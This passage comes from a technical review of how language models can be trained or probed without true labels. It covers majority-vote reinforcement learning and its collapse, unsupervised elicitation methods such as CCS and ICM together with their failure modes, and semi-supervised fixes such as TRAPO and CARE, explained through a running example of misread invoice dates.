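The training may have made existing abilities easier to use. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts. The paper concludes that short training mainly teaches a model to present its answers in a stable format, though longer training can also modestly improve its reasoning.

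He and colleagues also trained the model on six problems, one at a time, whose most confident answers were mostly wrong. The model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right, and these were the same two that had improved when the model trained on them directly. The results show that improvement can spread from one problem to another, but not how often it does.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

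Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how training can tolerate many wrong labels. Each update combines the changes from a whole batch of problems. In batches of 64 to 128, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem came from that problem itself. If wrong labels push the parameters in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel, while the useful changes shared by many problems add up.

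To test this, Wilson and colleagues reversed some of the correct rewards and measured the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one. The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the estimated cosine at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule that penalised the longest correct solutions and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones reduced it to 0.29, and reversing 30% by the same rule made it slightly negative. The errors of majority votes resembled the random ones, and the cosine was again about 1.

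A model that reads every Spanish date month-first applies the same wrong rule each time, so training on a larger batch of Spanish invoices would not cancel out the errors.

This explanation only partly fits the 32-problem experiment. Cancellation works best in large batches of varied problems, whereas He and colleagues used the same 32 at every step. Wilson and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate when training repeats the same problems. Even with new problems at each step, the errors they measured over nine steps accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Training with true answers also worked better, raising the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's majority votes on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5% after 20 steps, compared with 77.2% for majority rewards.

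### A critical number of problems

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation for collapse on large problem sets. Some parameters affect the answers to all problems in the same way, for example by making a particular number more likely. Training on each problem adds to the changes in these shared parameters, so the model can end up giving the same answer to every problem.

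Ding's model has N problems with two possible answers, A and B. The log-odds of A on problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

The parameter uᵢ affects only problem i, v affects all problems, and λ is the strength of the shared coupling. Training divides its steps among N problems, so each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the signal, while v receives a contribution from every problem. If half the problems favour A and half favour B, these contributions cancel at first, but random sampling then creates a small imbalance.

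Whether the imbalance grows depends on how decided the problems are. With three samples per vote, the average push on a problem's log-odds is proportional to

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

where p is the probability of A. Take two problems with log-odds of 0.5 and −0.5, so A has a probability of 62% on one and 38% on the other. The pushes are +0.058 and −0.058, which cancel. If a shared shift of 0.1 towards A moves the log-odds to 0.6 and −0.4, the pushes become +0.067 and −0.047. The total now favours A, so the shift grows. This happens as long as the model gives its preferred answer less than about 79%. Above that, F falls as confidence rises, and the total push reduces the shift.

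Training on each problem gradually moves it out of this undecided range, but this takes longer when there are more problems. The shared shift grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. With enough problems, it has time to overturn the preferences on one side before they become firm. The critical number is approximately

N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)]).

Here δ is the initial imbalance from sampling noise, a is the size of the initial log-odds, and F* = 0.096 is the largest value of F. For λ = 0.3, δ = 0.01 and a = 0.5, the formula gives a critical number of 4.61/(0.09 × 0.514), or about 100 problems. Halving the coupling λ to 0.15 raises this to about 400, or to about 460 if δ also halves, as Ding's estimate of δ implies. Doubling a to 1 has a larger effect. It raises the starting probability from 62% to 73% and, with λ still at 0.3, the critical number to about 890.

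In Ding's simulations, the critical number scaled as the coupling to the power of −2.2, close to the −2 in the formula. The transition matched the formula with ln(1/δ) replaced by 2.6. In the example, that would mean 56 problems instead of 100, so the formula gives only the order of magnitude of the limit.

### Tests on a small network

Ding then trained small Transformers, the type of network used in language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The networks learned first from labelled examples and then from their own majority answers. Some collapsed, giving the same answer to every input, and their accuracy fell to 50%. In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, but all six did with 512 or more.

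To test whether shared parameters were responsible, Ding built a version of the network that also processed each input with its two halves swapped and subtracted the second result from the first. The subtraction cancelled any change that affected all answers equally. None of the 168 runs with this version collapsed to a single answer. When Ding added a strong shared parameter, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. So in these networks, collapse depended on a shared direction.

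The theory was much less successful at predicting individual outcomes. Ding estimated the probability of collapse for all 924 runs from measurements of the networks taken before this training. For each combination of network, settings and number of problems, the forecast counted as correct if it matched what happened in most of the runs. It was correct for 71% of the combinations, while always predicting collapse would have been correct for 73%. The forecasts ranked the runs by risk fairly well, but their average probability of collapse was 46%, while the actual rate was 71%. For one network, the theory predicted almost no growth of the shared shift, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Changes in the couplings between problems during training caused some of these errors, but not all.

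Ding did not test a pretrained language model. Ding's theory fits He and colleagues' observation that collapse begins somewhere between 128 and 512 problems, but nobody has measured the coupling and noise needed to calculate a threshold for their model. Hwang and colleagues provide some evidence that problems influence one another in language models. When they trained on 64 questions together, the initial favourite won on 68%, compared with 83% when they trained on each question separately. Their simulation of the shared parameters had predicted 67% for training on the questions together.

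Ding also tried to prevent collapse with a bonus for using both answers equally often across the batch. With a large enough bonus, none of 24 runs ended up giving the same answer to every input, but accuracy still fell to about 50%. The networks had become confident in a different rule, unrelated to the sums, that divided the inputs evenly.

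## Training for consistency between related answers

Majority voting compares a model's answers to one question, but answers to different questions can also constrain one another. If a model accepts both "this invoice is from March" and "this invoice is not from March", the company can tell without a label that one answer is wrong. A model that gives every input the same answer fails this test, because a claim and its negation need different answers, but it would pass a check like FixMatch's, which only requires answers to altered copies of an input to agree. However, a rule unrelated to the task can still pass the negation test, just as it can satisfy Ding's bonus for using both answers equally often.

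### Contrast-Consistent Search

A language model may output a false statement even though its activations, the numbers it computes internally, contain enough information to identify the true one. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) to recover this information without labels. It works on yes-or-no questions:

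1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the model's activations for both versions.
2. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and do the same for the "No" versions. This removes the difference that the words themselves make.
3. Train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input, to give each version a probability of being true. The language model itself does not change.

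Let p⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version. The probe minimises the average of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is 0 when one of them is 0. Both terms are needed because a useless probe can minimize either one alone. Always answering 0.5 gives no consistency loss but a confidence loss of 0.25, while always answering 0 gives no confidence loss but a consistency loss of 1. By comparison, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

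The loss does not determine which answers are true. A probe that minimizes the loss perfectly still does so if true and false are swapped throughout, much as Steinhardt and Liang's agreement rates fit two opposite sets of labels. Burns and colleagues reported results for whichever assignment of true and false gave the higher accuracy. Choosing it this way requires labels, but they suggest that statements joined by "and" could identify the correct assignment without them.

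On ten datasets, including film reviews and common-sense questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after an adjustment that made both answers equally frequent. A probe trained on the true labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained more information than CCS recovered.

CCS also stayed accurate when Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. With the UnifiedQA model, these questions lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. It is less clear that the model knew the truth and imitated the mistakes, because correctly answered questions had a similar effect.

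The consistency loss may contribute little. Burns and colleagues also applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most, to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations. This method doesn't use the loss, but it still reached 70.1% accuracy. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing the two versions of each question, which works if truth is the most prominent remaining difference between them.

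### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" version of a question a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 when an invoice number is odd, and the reverse when it is even. The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are 0 whether or not the answers are true.

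A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Such a probe can be made to give any chosen set of answers by replacing both probabilities p with 1 − p wherever its answer differs from the chosen one. With a small correction to make the confidence loss symmetrical, this replacement does not change the total loss.

The theorems prove only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to represent the property, or training may find another solution, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and inserted a line giving the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert, but her opinions were random.

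Without Alice's opinion in the prompt, CCS and PCA classified the reviews well. With it, both predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe trained on true labels still worked, so the information about the review was still present. A single mention of Alice's opinion did not have this effect with an instruction-tuned model, but repeating it several times had a similar effect. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected only whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice, rather than Alice's opinion.

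*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a remedy that sorts the pairs of activations into clusters and then subtracts the averages within each cluster. This should remove a distracting feature, such as Alice's opinion, if the clusters correspond to it.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a stronger kind of consistency. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The model sees the other labelled examples in its prompt and assigns a probability to the label in question. The score of a whole set is

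U = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions).

The first part is called mutual predictability, and α is its weight. Simple rules define what counts as a contradiction. For example, two different answers to the same mathematics problem cannot both be correct.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements: "lying is more harmless than honesty", its reverse, "hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code", and its reverse. Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so only four of the 16 possible labellings are consistent. One of these is right about both pairs and another is wrong about both. Both satisfy the consistency rules, but the correct labels are easier for the model to predict because it has learned what "harmless" means. ICM can therefore choose between a set of labels and its exact opposite, which the CCS loss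 cannot do.

The penalty for contradictions is surprisingly weak, so labelling every answer "true" can score higher than labelling the answers correctly. Suppose there are two pairs of contradictory answers, and the model predicts each of the four correct labels with a probability of 0.9. With α = 50, the starting value that Wen and colleagues use, the correct labelling scores 50 × 4 × ln 0.9 = −21. If every label is "true", the pattern is easier to predict. At a probability of 0.95 per label, the first term is 50 × 4 × ln 0.95 = −10. The formula counts each contradictory pair in both orders, so the two pairs subtract 4 points, for a total of −14.

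ICM therefore repairs contradictions directly during its search. It starts with eight randomly labelled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the model's most probable label, and replaces any contradictory labels with the highest-scoring consistent combination. If the total score rises, the change stays. If the score falls by Δ, the change stays with probability e^(−Δ/T), which helps the search escape from poor early labels. T starts at 10 and falls over time, so a change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of staying at first and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps.

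### Results compared with human labels

Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on labels from different sources. The tasks were to check solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), to judge answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca). The CCS column shows results for probes on the models' activations.

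| Task | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from ICM | Labels supplied with the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

On Alpaca, each supplied training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four people. So ICM did better than individual annotators, but not better than a careful panel. On another task, predicting which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM was about 80% accurate, compared with 60% for human judges.

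Wen and colleagues also labelled 5,000 comparisons with a larger-scale version of ICM, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with a reward model that had learned from high-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. The ICM reward model was less accurate on average than the one trained on human labels.

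These results depend on the model already having the right concept. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

ICM's labels also worked better as examples in a prompt than equally accurate labels with random errors. The opposite was true in the addition experiment, where a small Transformer trained on its own answers. The difference may be because a pretrained model uses examples in a prompt mainly to identify which task to perform, and coherent labels identify a task more clearly than randomly corrupted ones. Coherent labels for the wrong task would identify that task just as clearly.

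### Why coherent labels can be accurate

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of such methods. It defines coherence as the logarithm of the joint probability that the pretrained model gives to a set of answers. ICM optimises a closely related quantity.

The most coherent set of answers can differ from the set made up of the most probable answer to each question. In one example, 35% of people put mustard on burgers and 30% mayonnaise, while 35% dip their fries in ketchup and 30% in mayonnaise. The same people choose mayonnaise for both, so that combination has a probability of 30%. Mustard with ketchup, which combines the most common answer to each question, has a probability of only 17.5%.

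Qiu and colleagues prove a lower limit on accuracy for a method that combines coherence with some labelled examples. The limit depends on how many bits the model needs to encode the correct answers, and each extra bit halves the joint probability the model gives them. With 10,000 labelled examples and a 5% chance that the limit doesn't hold, guaranteed accuracy is about 80% if the correct answers need 100 bits, but only 37% if they need 1,000. The guarantee is useful only when the correct answers are already fairly probable under the model, and there is no guarantee without labelled examples.

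### Bootstrapped prompting

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that much simpler methods achieve most of ICM's gains. In one of these methods, bootstrapped prompting, the model first answers some questions without examples. Its answers become the examples in the prompt for a second batch, and its answers to that batch become the examples for a third. The examples in each prompt have equal numbers of "true" and "false" labels.

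Even prompting with randomly labelled examples closed 53% to 93% of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones, depending on the task. The examples show the model the format and the subject even when their labels are random. Bootstrapping combined with rules against contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

Bootstrapping also needs much less compute than ICM. The number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of examples, whereas in ICM it grows with the square. Labelling 1,000 examples took about 40 minutes with bootstrapping, while ICM needed hours for 256. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM's results. On Alpaca, its label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before all the examples had labels.

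They also found that, on TruthfulQA, the rule against contradictions used the true labels to decide which answers had to match. For example, it required London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg to receive the same label as answers to one question about Europe's cities. If the model confidently labels one of them false, the rule correctly labels the other three false as well. The 90.9% for ICM therefore overstates what it can do without labels.

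The advantage of true labels also grew with more data. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples raised accuracy by roughly another 10 percentage points with true labels. The simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that larger training runs on true labels teach the model something new, which its own labels cannot do. They did not test ICM at this size.

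### Features more prominent than the truth

The usual benchmarks favour these methods because true and false examples are about equally common, every question has an answer, and few other features stand out as much as correctness. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removed these advantages one at a time. They tested CCS, PCA and bootstrapped prompting, but not ICM itself, on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They also tested a probe trained on labelled examples of the easier task of judging which of two numbers is larger.

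The first experiment was a more realistic version of the one with Alice. The prompt contained a mathematics problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points.

Less prominent features did less harm. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when Canavan and colleagues added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, and most stayed within 2 points when they rewrote it in the past or future tense. They also tried the cluster-based normalisation on the professor prompts, but it made no appreciable difference.

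Stating the task clearly in the prompt did not solve the problem either. LIAR is a collection of political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, almost every method's answers still matched the statement's political leaning better than its correctness. When the prompt asked whether a comment from a news site was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched toxicity at least about as well as explicitness.

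These systematic errors don't necessarily produce contradictions. For example, a probe that calls every left-wing statement true and every right-wing statement false is consistent if it gives each statement's negation the opposite label.

### Unbalanced training sets

Many practical uses involve looking for rare problems, so most of the unlabelled examples are of one kind. This should be a serious difficulty for CCS. If every claim in the training set is wrong, every "Yes" version is false and every "No" version is true. Subtracting each group's average should then remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No".

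The opposite happened on the mathematics problems. CCS and PCA did as well or better when all the training solutions were incorrect as when half were correct, but much worse when all were correct. Canavan and colleagues call the first result surprising and do not explain it. The argument about averages implies that the all-incorrect and all-correct cases should be equally difficult, so it must be incomplete.

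A more practical test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. AUC measured how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on comparisons of numbers exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. This probe was not trained on the command sequences, so their imbalance could not affect it.

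The poor results had causes other than imbalance. Canavan and colleagues report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the same work, that the methods already did poorly on balanced sets of commands, partly because features such as length stood out.

### Questions the model cannot answer

A reliable method should be less confident about questions without a knowable answer. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions on topics such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Ideally, the method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions.

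They measured relative confidence, the share of the variance in all the scores that comes from differences among the mathematics scores. It is close to 100% in the ideal case and 50% if mathematics and politics questions receive the same distribution of scores. If the average scores are equal and the variance is 4 for mathematics and 3 for politics, relative confidence is 4/7, or 57%.

Every unsupervised method, and every method that used only the easy labels, stayed below 60%, even though some had an AUC above 0.8 on the mathematics. CCS learned to separate mathematics from politics instead of correct from incorrect. Bootstrapped prompting classified all politically liberal answers as correct. Its answers were coherent and confident, even though the political questions had no correct answers.

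### Ensembles and labels from an easier task

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to combine 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that some would track the truth even if the most prominent direction did not. The probes used either random directions or the main directions found by PCA. One version built a consensus by adding the probes one at a time, reversing any that disagreed with the ensemble so far on at least half of the examples.

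The ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that did not track political leaning on LIAR, but on the news comments they tracked toxicity, as most of the other methods did. Voting does not select for the intended feature, so it probably succeeds only when the distracting feature dominates a few directions rather than most.

The second remedy added labels from the easier task, comparing numbers. Canavan and colleagues either trained one probe on both the CCS loss and the labelled comparisons, or gave more weight in an ensemble to probes that did well on the comparisons. The labels can rule out a feature that gives wrong answers about numbers. But they cannot rule out political leaning, because a statement such as "57 is larger than 43" has none.

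Adding unlabelled data can even give worse results than using the easy labels alone. On the mostly safe command sequences, the larger model's probe reached 0.87 with only the easy labels, while no method that combined them with unlabelled commands exceeded 0.75. Neither remedy worked reliably across the tests. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed in deployment, since nobody has the labels that would reveal them. They did not test weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels.

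### Errors that more constraints could expose

Canavan and colleagues also did not test richer constraints, which could expose a systematic error when it conflicts with something else the model gets right. Suppose a Spanish invoice is dated 03/04/2026, is due on 03/05/2026 and allows 30 days for payment. Neither date alone would reveal that the model is reading dates month-first. But that reading gives 4 and 5 March, which are only one day apart and so contradict the payment terms. Read day-first, the dates are 3 April and 3 May, which are exactly 30 days apart.

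The conflict does not show which reading is wrong. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.96 that all of this supplier's dates are month-first and 0.03 that they are all day-first, and is 90% sure that it has read each invoice's payment terms correctly. With one conflicting invoice, the most probable explanation is that the model misread the terms, because 0.96 × 0.10 = 0.096 is more than 0.03 × 0.90 = 0.027. With two such invoices, the products are 0.96 × 0.10² = 0.010 and 0.03 × 0.90² = 0.024, so day-first dates become the more probable explanation. The model then corrects a systematic error without a label.

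This works only if the supplier uses one date order throughout and the errors in reading the terms are independent. If the model misread "30 días" in the same way on every invoice, a second invoice would add no evidence against the month-first reading.

Adding constraints also cannot separate the truth from a false account that satisfies all of them. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps predict what those people write. A set of beliefs can be logically consistent without being true. In another of their experiments, Alice classified texts correctly except for those about companies, which she deliberately mislabelled because she disliked capitalism. On the texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's labels, while PCA mostly gave the correct ones.

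A small-scale experiment suggests that coherence also protects false rules during training. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions that the data generator could have produced. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%.

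When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, preferred the correct solution 59.0% of the time. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, that fell to 48.8%, and the shortfall below 50% came from differences in length. Frequency mattered more than truth when the errors followed one rule. In a related test where the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs.

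One false rule was an exception, with a score of 55.6% for the correct solutions. It changed only the first multiplication in each solution, so it may have clashed with the remaining correct steps. Krestnikov also found that models preferred the correct solution over a coherent false one more often in a variant with chained verification, but did not measure this variant with the stricter score. Both results fit the idea that a false rule is easier to reject when it has to agree with more facts.

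Shrivastava and colleagues expect a similar difficulty with human beliefs that are prominent and consistent but wrong. The difficulty is greatest when a false belief agrees with everything else the model can check. If the Spanish invoices show no due date, weekday or other detail that depends on the order of day and month, reading the dates month-first contradicts nothing else on the invoices. As in the two-worlds argument, the company then needs outside information to tell which reading is correct.

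## Adding labelled data

A label for one Spanish invoice supplies information that no number of unlabelled scans can. If a clerk records 03/04/2026 as 3 April, the label rules out the possibility that the supplier writes the month first.

Clerks make mistakes, so one label isn't conclusive. In the example with the payment terms, the model gives a probability of 0.96 that all of this supplier's dates are month-first and 0.03 that they are all day-first. If the clerk is right 99% of the time, a label of 3 April changes the comparison to 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0096 for month-first against 0.03 × 0.99 = 0.0297 for day-first, which makes day-first about three times as likely. A second label of the same kind makes it about 300 times as likely, provided the clerk's mistakes are independent.

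### What a model learns from one label

This calculation assumes that the model will treat all the supplier's dates alike, but it may not learn to do so. It can fit the label by memorising that one scan and still misread every other Spanish invoice. It can also start reading every date with slashes day-first, and so misread the American ones. To correct the whole group without introducing new errors, it has to learn to use the Madrid address to decide when to read a date day-first. Keeping American invoices in the training data discourages the model from reading every date day-first, and adding labels from several Spanish suppliers makes memorising harder.

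The effect of a label also depends on the training method. Ordinary supervised training directly raises the probability p of the correct answer. With the loss −ln p, the gradient with respect to that answer's log-odds has magnitude 1 − p, so the most confident mistakes get the strongest correction. If the model gives the correct reading a probability of 0.03, for example, the magnitude is 0.97.

Reinforcement learning only scores answers that the model has produced. If the model reads the date correctly in 3% of samples, 78% of groups of eight samples contain no correct reading. Every sample in those groups gets a reward of 0, so the label has no effect.

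### Mixing true answers with the model's own votes

Labels are expensive, so an obvious plan is to label a few questions and reward agreement or confidence on the rest. In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that this simple mixture gains very little. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 19.0% before training.

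| Training problems | Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled | Best unsupervised method | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labelled | True answers only | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled, 3,000 unlabelled | Best simple mixture | 40.0% |
| 1,000 labelled, 3,000 unlabelled | TRAPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 labelled | True answers only | 43.1% |
| 4,000 labelled, 12,000 unlabelled | TRAPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 labelled | True answers only | 45.5% |

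The best simple mixture scored 0.6 points higher than training on the 1,000 labelled problems alone, and a mixture with ordinary majority votes scored 0.2 points lower. Correct rewards on some problems don't stop the training from rewarding wrong answers on others.

TRAPO uses the labelled problems to decide which majority answers to trust:

1. Train on the labelled problems alone for a warm-up period. In each pass, record every labelled problem's pass rate, which is the share of samples that match its true answer.
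2. For each unlabelled problem, record the share of samples that match the current majority answer.
3. Compare each unlabelled problem's list of shares with the average list of pass rates for the labelled problems. The measure is the cosine, which is 1 if the two lists are proportional.
4. Continue training on the labelled problems and on the unlabelled ones with the highest cosines or with a cosine above a threshold. Include the selected problems in later averages.

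Suppose the average pass rate on the labelled problems rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and then 0.7. If an unlabelled problem's majority share rises from 0.2 to 0.35 and then 0.5, the cosine between the two sequences is almost exactly 1. If the share falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and then 0.3, the cosine is 0.81. The method assumes that if training on the labelled problems also improves the skills an unlabelled problem needs, that problem's majority share will rise at a similar pace. The experiments supported this assumption fairly well. The tenth of unlabelled problems with the highest similarity outperformed the lowest tenth by over 40%.

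Most of the improvement in the table still comes from the labels. Training on 1,000 labelled problems did better than training on 45,000 unlabelled ones, and TRAPO then gained 3.2 points by adding 3,000 unlabelled problems. With 4,000 labels, TRAPO matched the average score from training on 45,000 labels, although it was slightly behind on AIME 2024 and AMC. TRAPO also improved Llama-3.1-8B steadily, while unsupervised training of that model collapsed within tens of steps.

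A systematic error can pass TRAPO's test. A misread Spanish date with a majority share of 0.96 in all three passes has a cosine of 0.95. If the labelled examples are all American invoices, training on them may even make the model read Spanish dates month-first more consistently, so that agreement on the wrong reading rises along with accuracy on the American dates.

Labels from another domain can still help if they teach something that carries over. Yang and colleagues combined 1,000 labelled mathematics problems with 1,000 unlabelled problems from other fields. TRAPO averaged 56.9% on three benchmarks outside mathematics, close to the 57.8% from training on 2,000 labelled problems. Simply combining the labels with an unsupervised method did worse, and for three of the four unsupervised methods, adding the labels lowered the average.

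*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same team, later repeated the comparison with a newer model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and harder problems. With the answers to 10% of the problems, TRAPO reached 43.8% on the mathematics benchmarks. That was only 1.1 points more than using majority votes with no labels, and 2.9 points less than training with all the answers.

Another method, GeoMin, reached 47.9%, 1.2 points more than training with all the answers. It uses the labelled problems to learn how the network's internal activations differ between correct and incorrect solutions. It then accepts a majority answer if the solutions that reach it resemble correct ones and the others resemble incorrect ones.

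The choice of pseudo-labels mattered more in a commercial test, in which a model assigned loan applicants to credit bands. Training used 500 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases. Compared with using the labelled cases alone, adding pseudo-labels from ordinary majority votes lowered the score by 3%, while TRAPO raised it by 11% and GeoMin by 14%.

A good result with few labels is hard to interpret without a run on the labelled examples alone. In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) trained a model to check claims against documents by breaking each claim into questions. With true verdicts for 10% of the training claims and majority votes for the rest, its average accuracy on nine benchmarks, weighting true and false claims equally, was 84.6%, compared with 86.3% with all the true verdicts and 83.7% before training. The main results include no run on the 10% alone, so it isn't clear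 whether the votes helped. Roy Dipta and colleagues also used the true verdicts to select all the training claims, including those they then treated as unlabelled.

### Choosing which questions to label

TRAPO uses a given set of labelled problems, but a company with a budget for a few hundred labels can choose which problems to label. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first tested whether wrong majority answers cause this kind of training to collapse. When they used the true answers to leave out every problem with a wrong majority, accuracy stayed stable.

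A label is therefore most useful where it replaces a harmful pseudo-label. To measure this, Wang and colleagues calculate the GRPO weights of a problem's samples twice, once with the true answer and once with the majority answer. If the two sets of weights are Aᵢ and Ãᵢ, the Corrective Advantage Gap (CAG) is

√(Σ(Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)²).

It is 0 if the majority answer is correct. The table shows the formula's values for eight samples when the most frequent answer is wrong.

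| Samples with the most frequent answer | Samples with the correct answer | Other wrong answers, all different | CAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 5.66 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 5.02 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4.55 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 2.83 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When seven samples are wrong and one is right, the correct sample gets a weight of −2.65 if the majority answer is used as the label and +2.65 if the true answer is used. The other weights also change sign, so the pseudo-label pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction.

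When all eight samples give the same wrong answer, the model learns nothing from GRPO with either label. The measure therefore assigns no value to labelling the most systematic errors. For the Spanish date, the company would usually do better to train directly on the clerk's answer.

Calculating the CAG requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, predicts the CAG before getting a label. A small classifier estimates whether each majority answer is right, using the model's activations, the lengths of the solutions and the distribution of answers. CARE trains the model on the majority answers that seem most reliable. For the remaining problems, another classifier estimates how many samples are correct, which determines the CAG. CARE gets labels for the problems with the highest expected CAG and discards the rest.

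The next table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Except in the first and last rows, each method had true answers for 20% of the problems. All but CARE used majority answers for the remaining 80%.

| Problems with true answers | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Random choice | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Most varied answers | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
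| Highest true CAG | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE's choice | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labelling a random fifth of the problems, or the fifth with the most varied answers, was hardly better than labelling none, because the wrong majority answers on the other problems still caused collapse. CARE recovered 55% to 88% of the gap between labelling nothing and labelling everything. On the smallest model, it matched full labelling with only 40% of the problems labelled.

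Discarding doubtful pseudo-labels probably explains much of CARE's success. CARE did better than selection by the true CAG, which picks the most valuable labels without error but keeps the wrong majority answers that the budget doesn't cover. The other selection methods improved when Wang and colleagues discarded all the unlabelled problems. CARE still beat most of these runs, so the pseudo-labels it keeps seem to help.

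This approach may need more labels than even a 20% budget provides. Wang and colleagues aimed to maximise the accuracy of the best checkpoint in each run, and a company would need further labels to find that checkpoint.

### Doubly robust self-training

A labelled sample of the deployment data can also show how wrong the pseudo-labels are on average, so that training can subtract the error. In *Doubly Robust Self-Training* (2023), Zhu and colleagues combine three averages:

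loss against the pseudo-labels, over all inputs
− loss against the pseudo-labels, over the labelled inputs
+ loss against the true labels, over the labelled inputs.

If the pseudo-labels are right, the two averages over the labelled inputs cancel, and the model learns from all the data. If the pseudo-labels are wrong, the two averages that use them roughly cancel because both contain the same kinds of mistake, leaving mostly the loss against the true labels.

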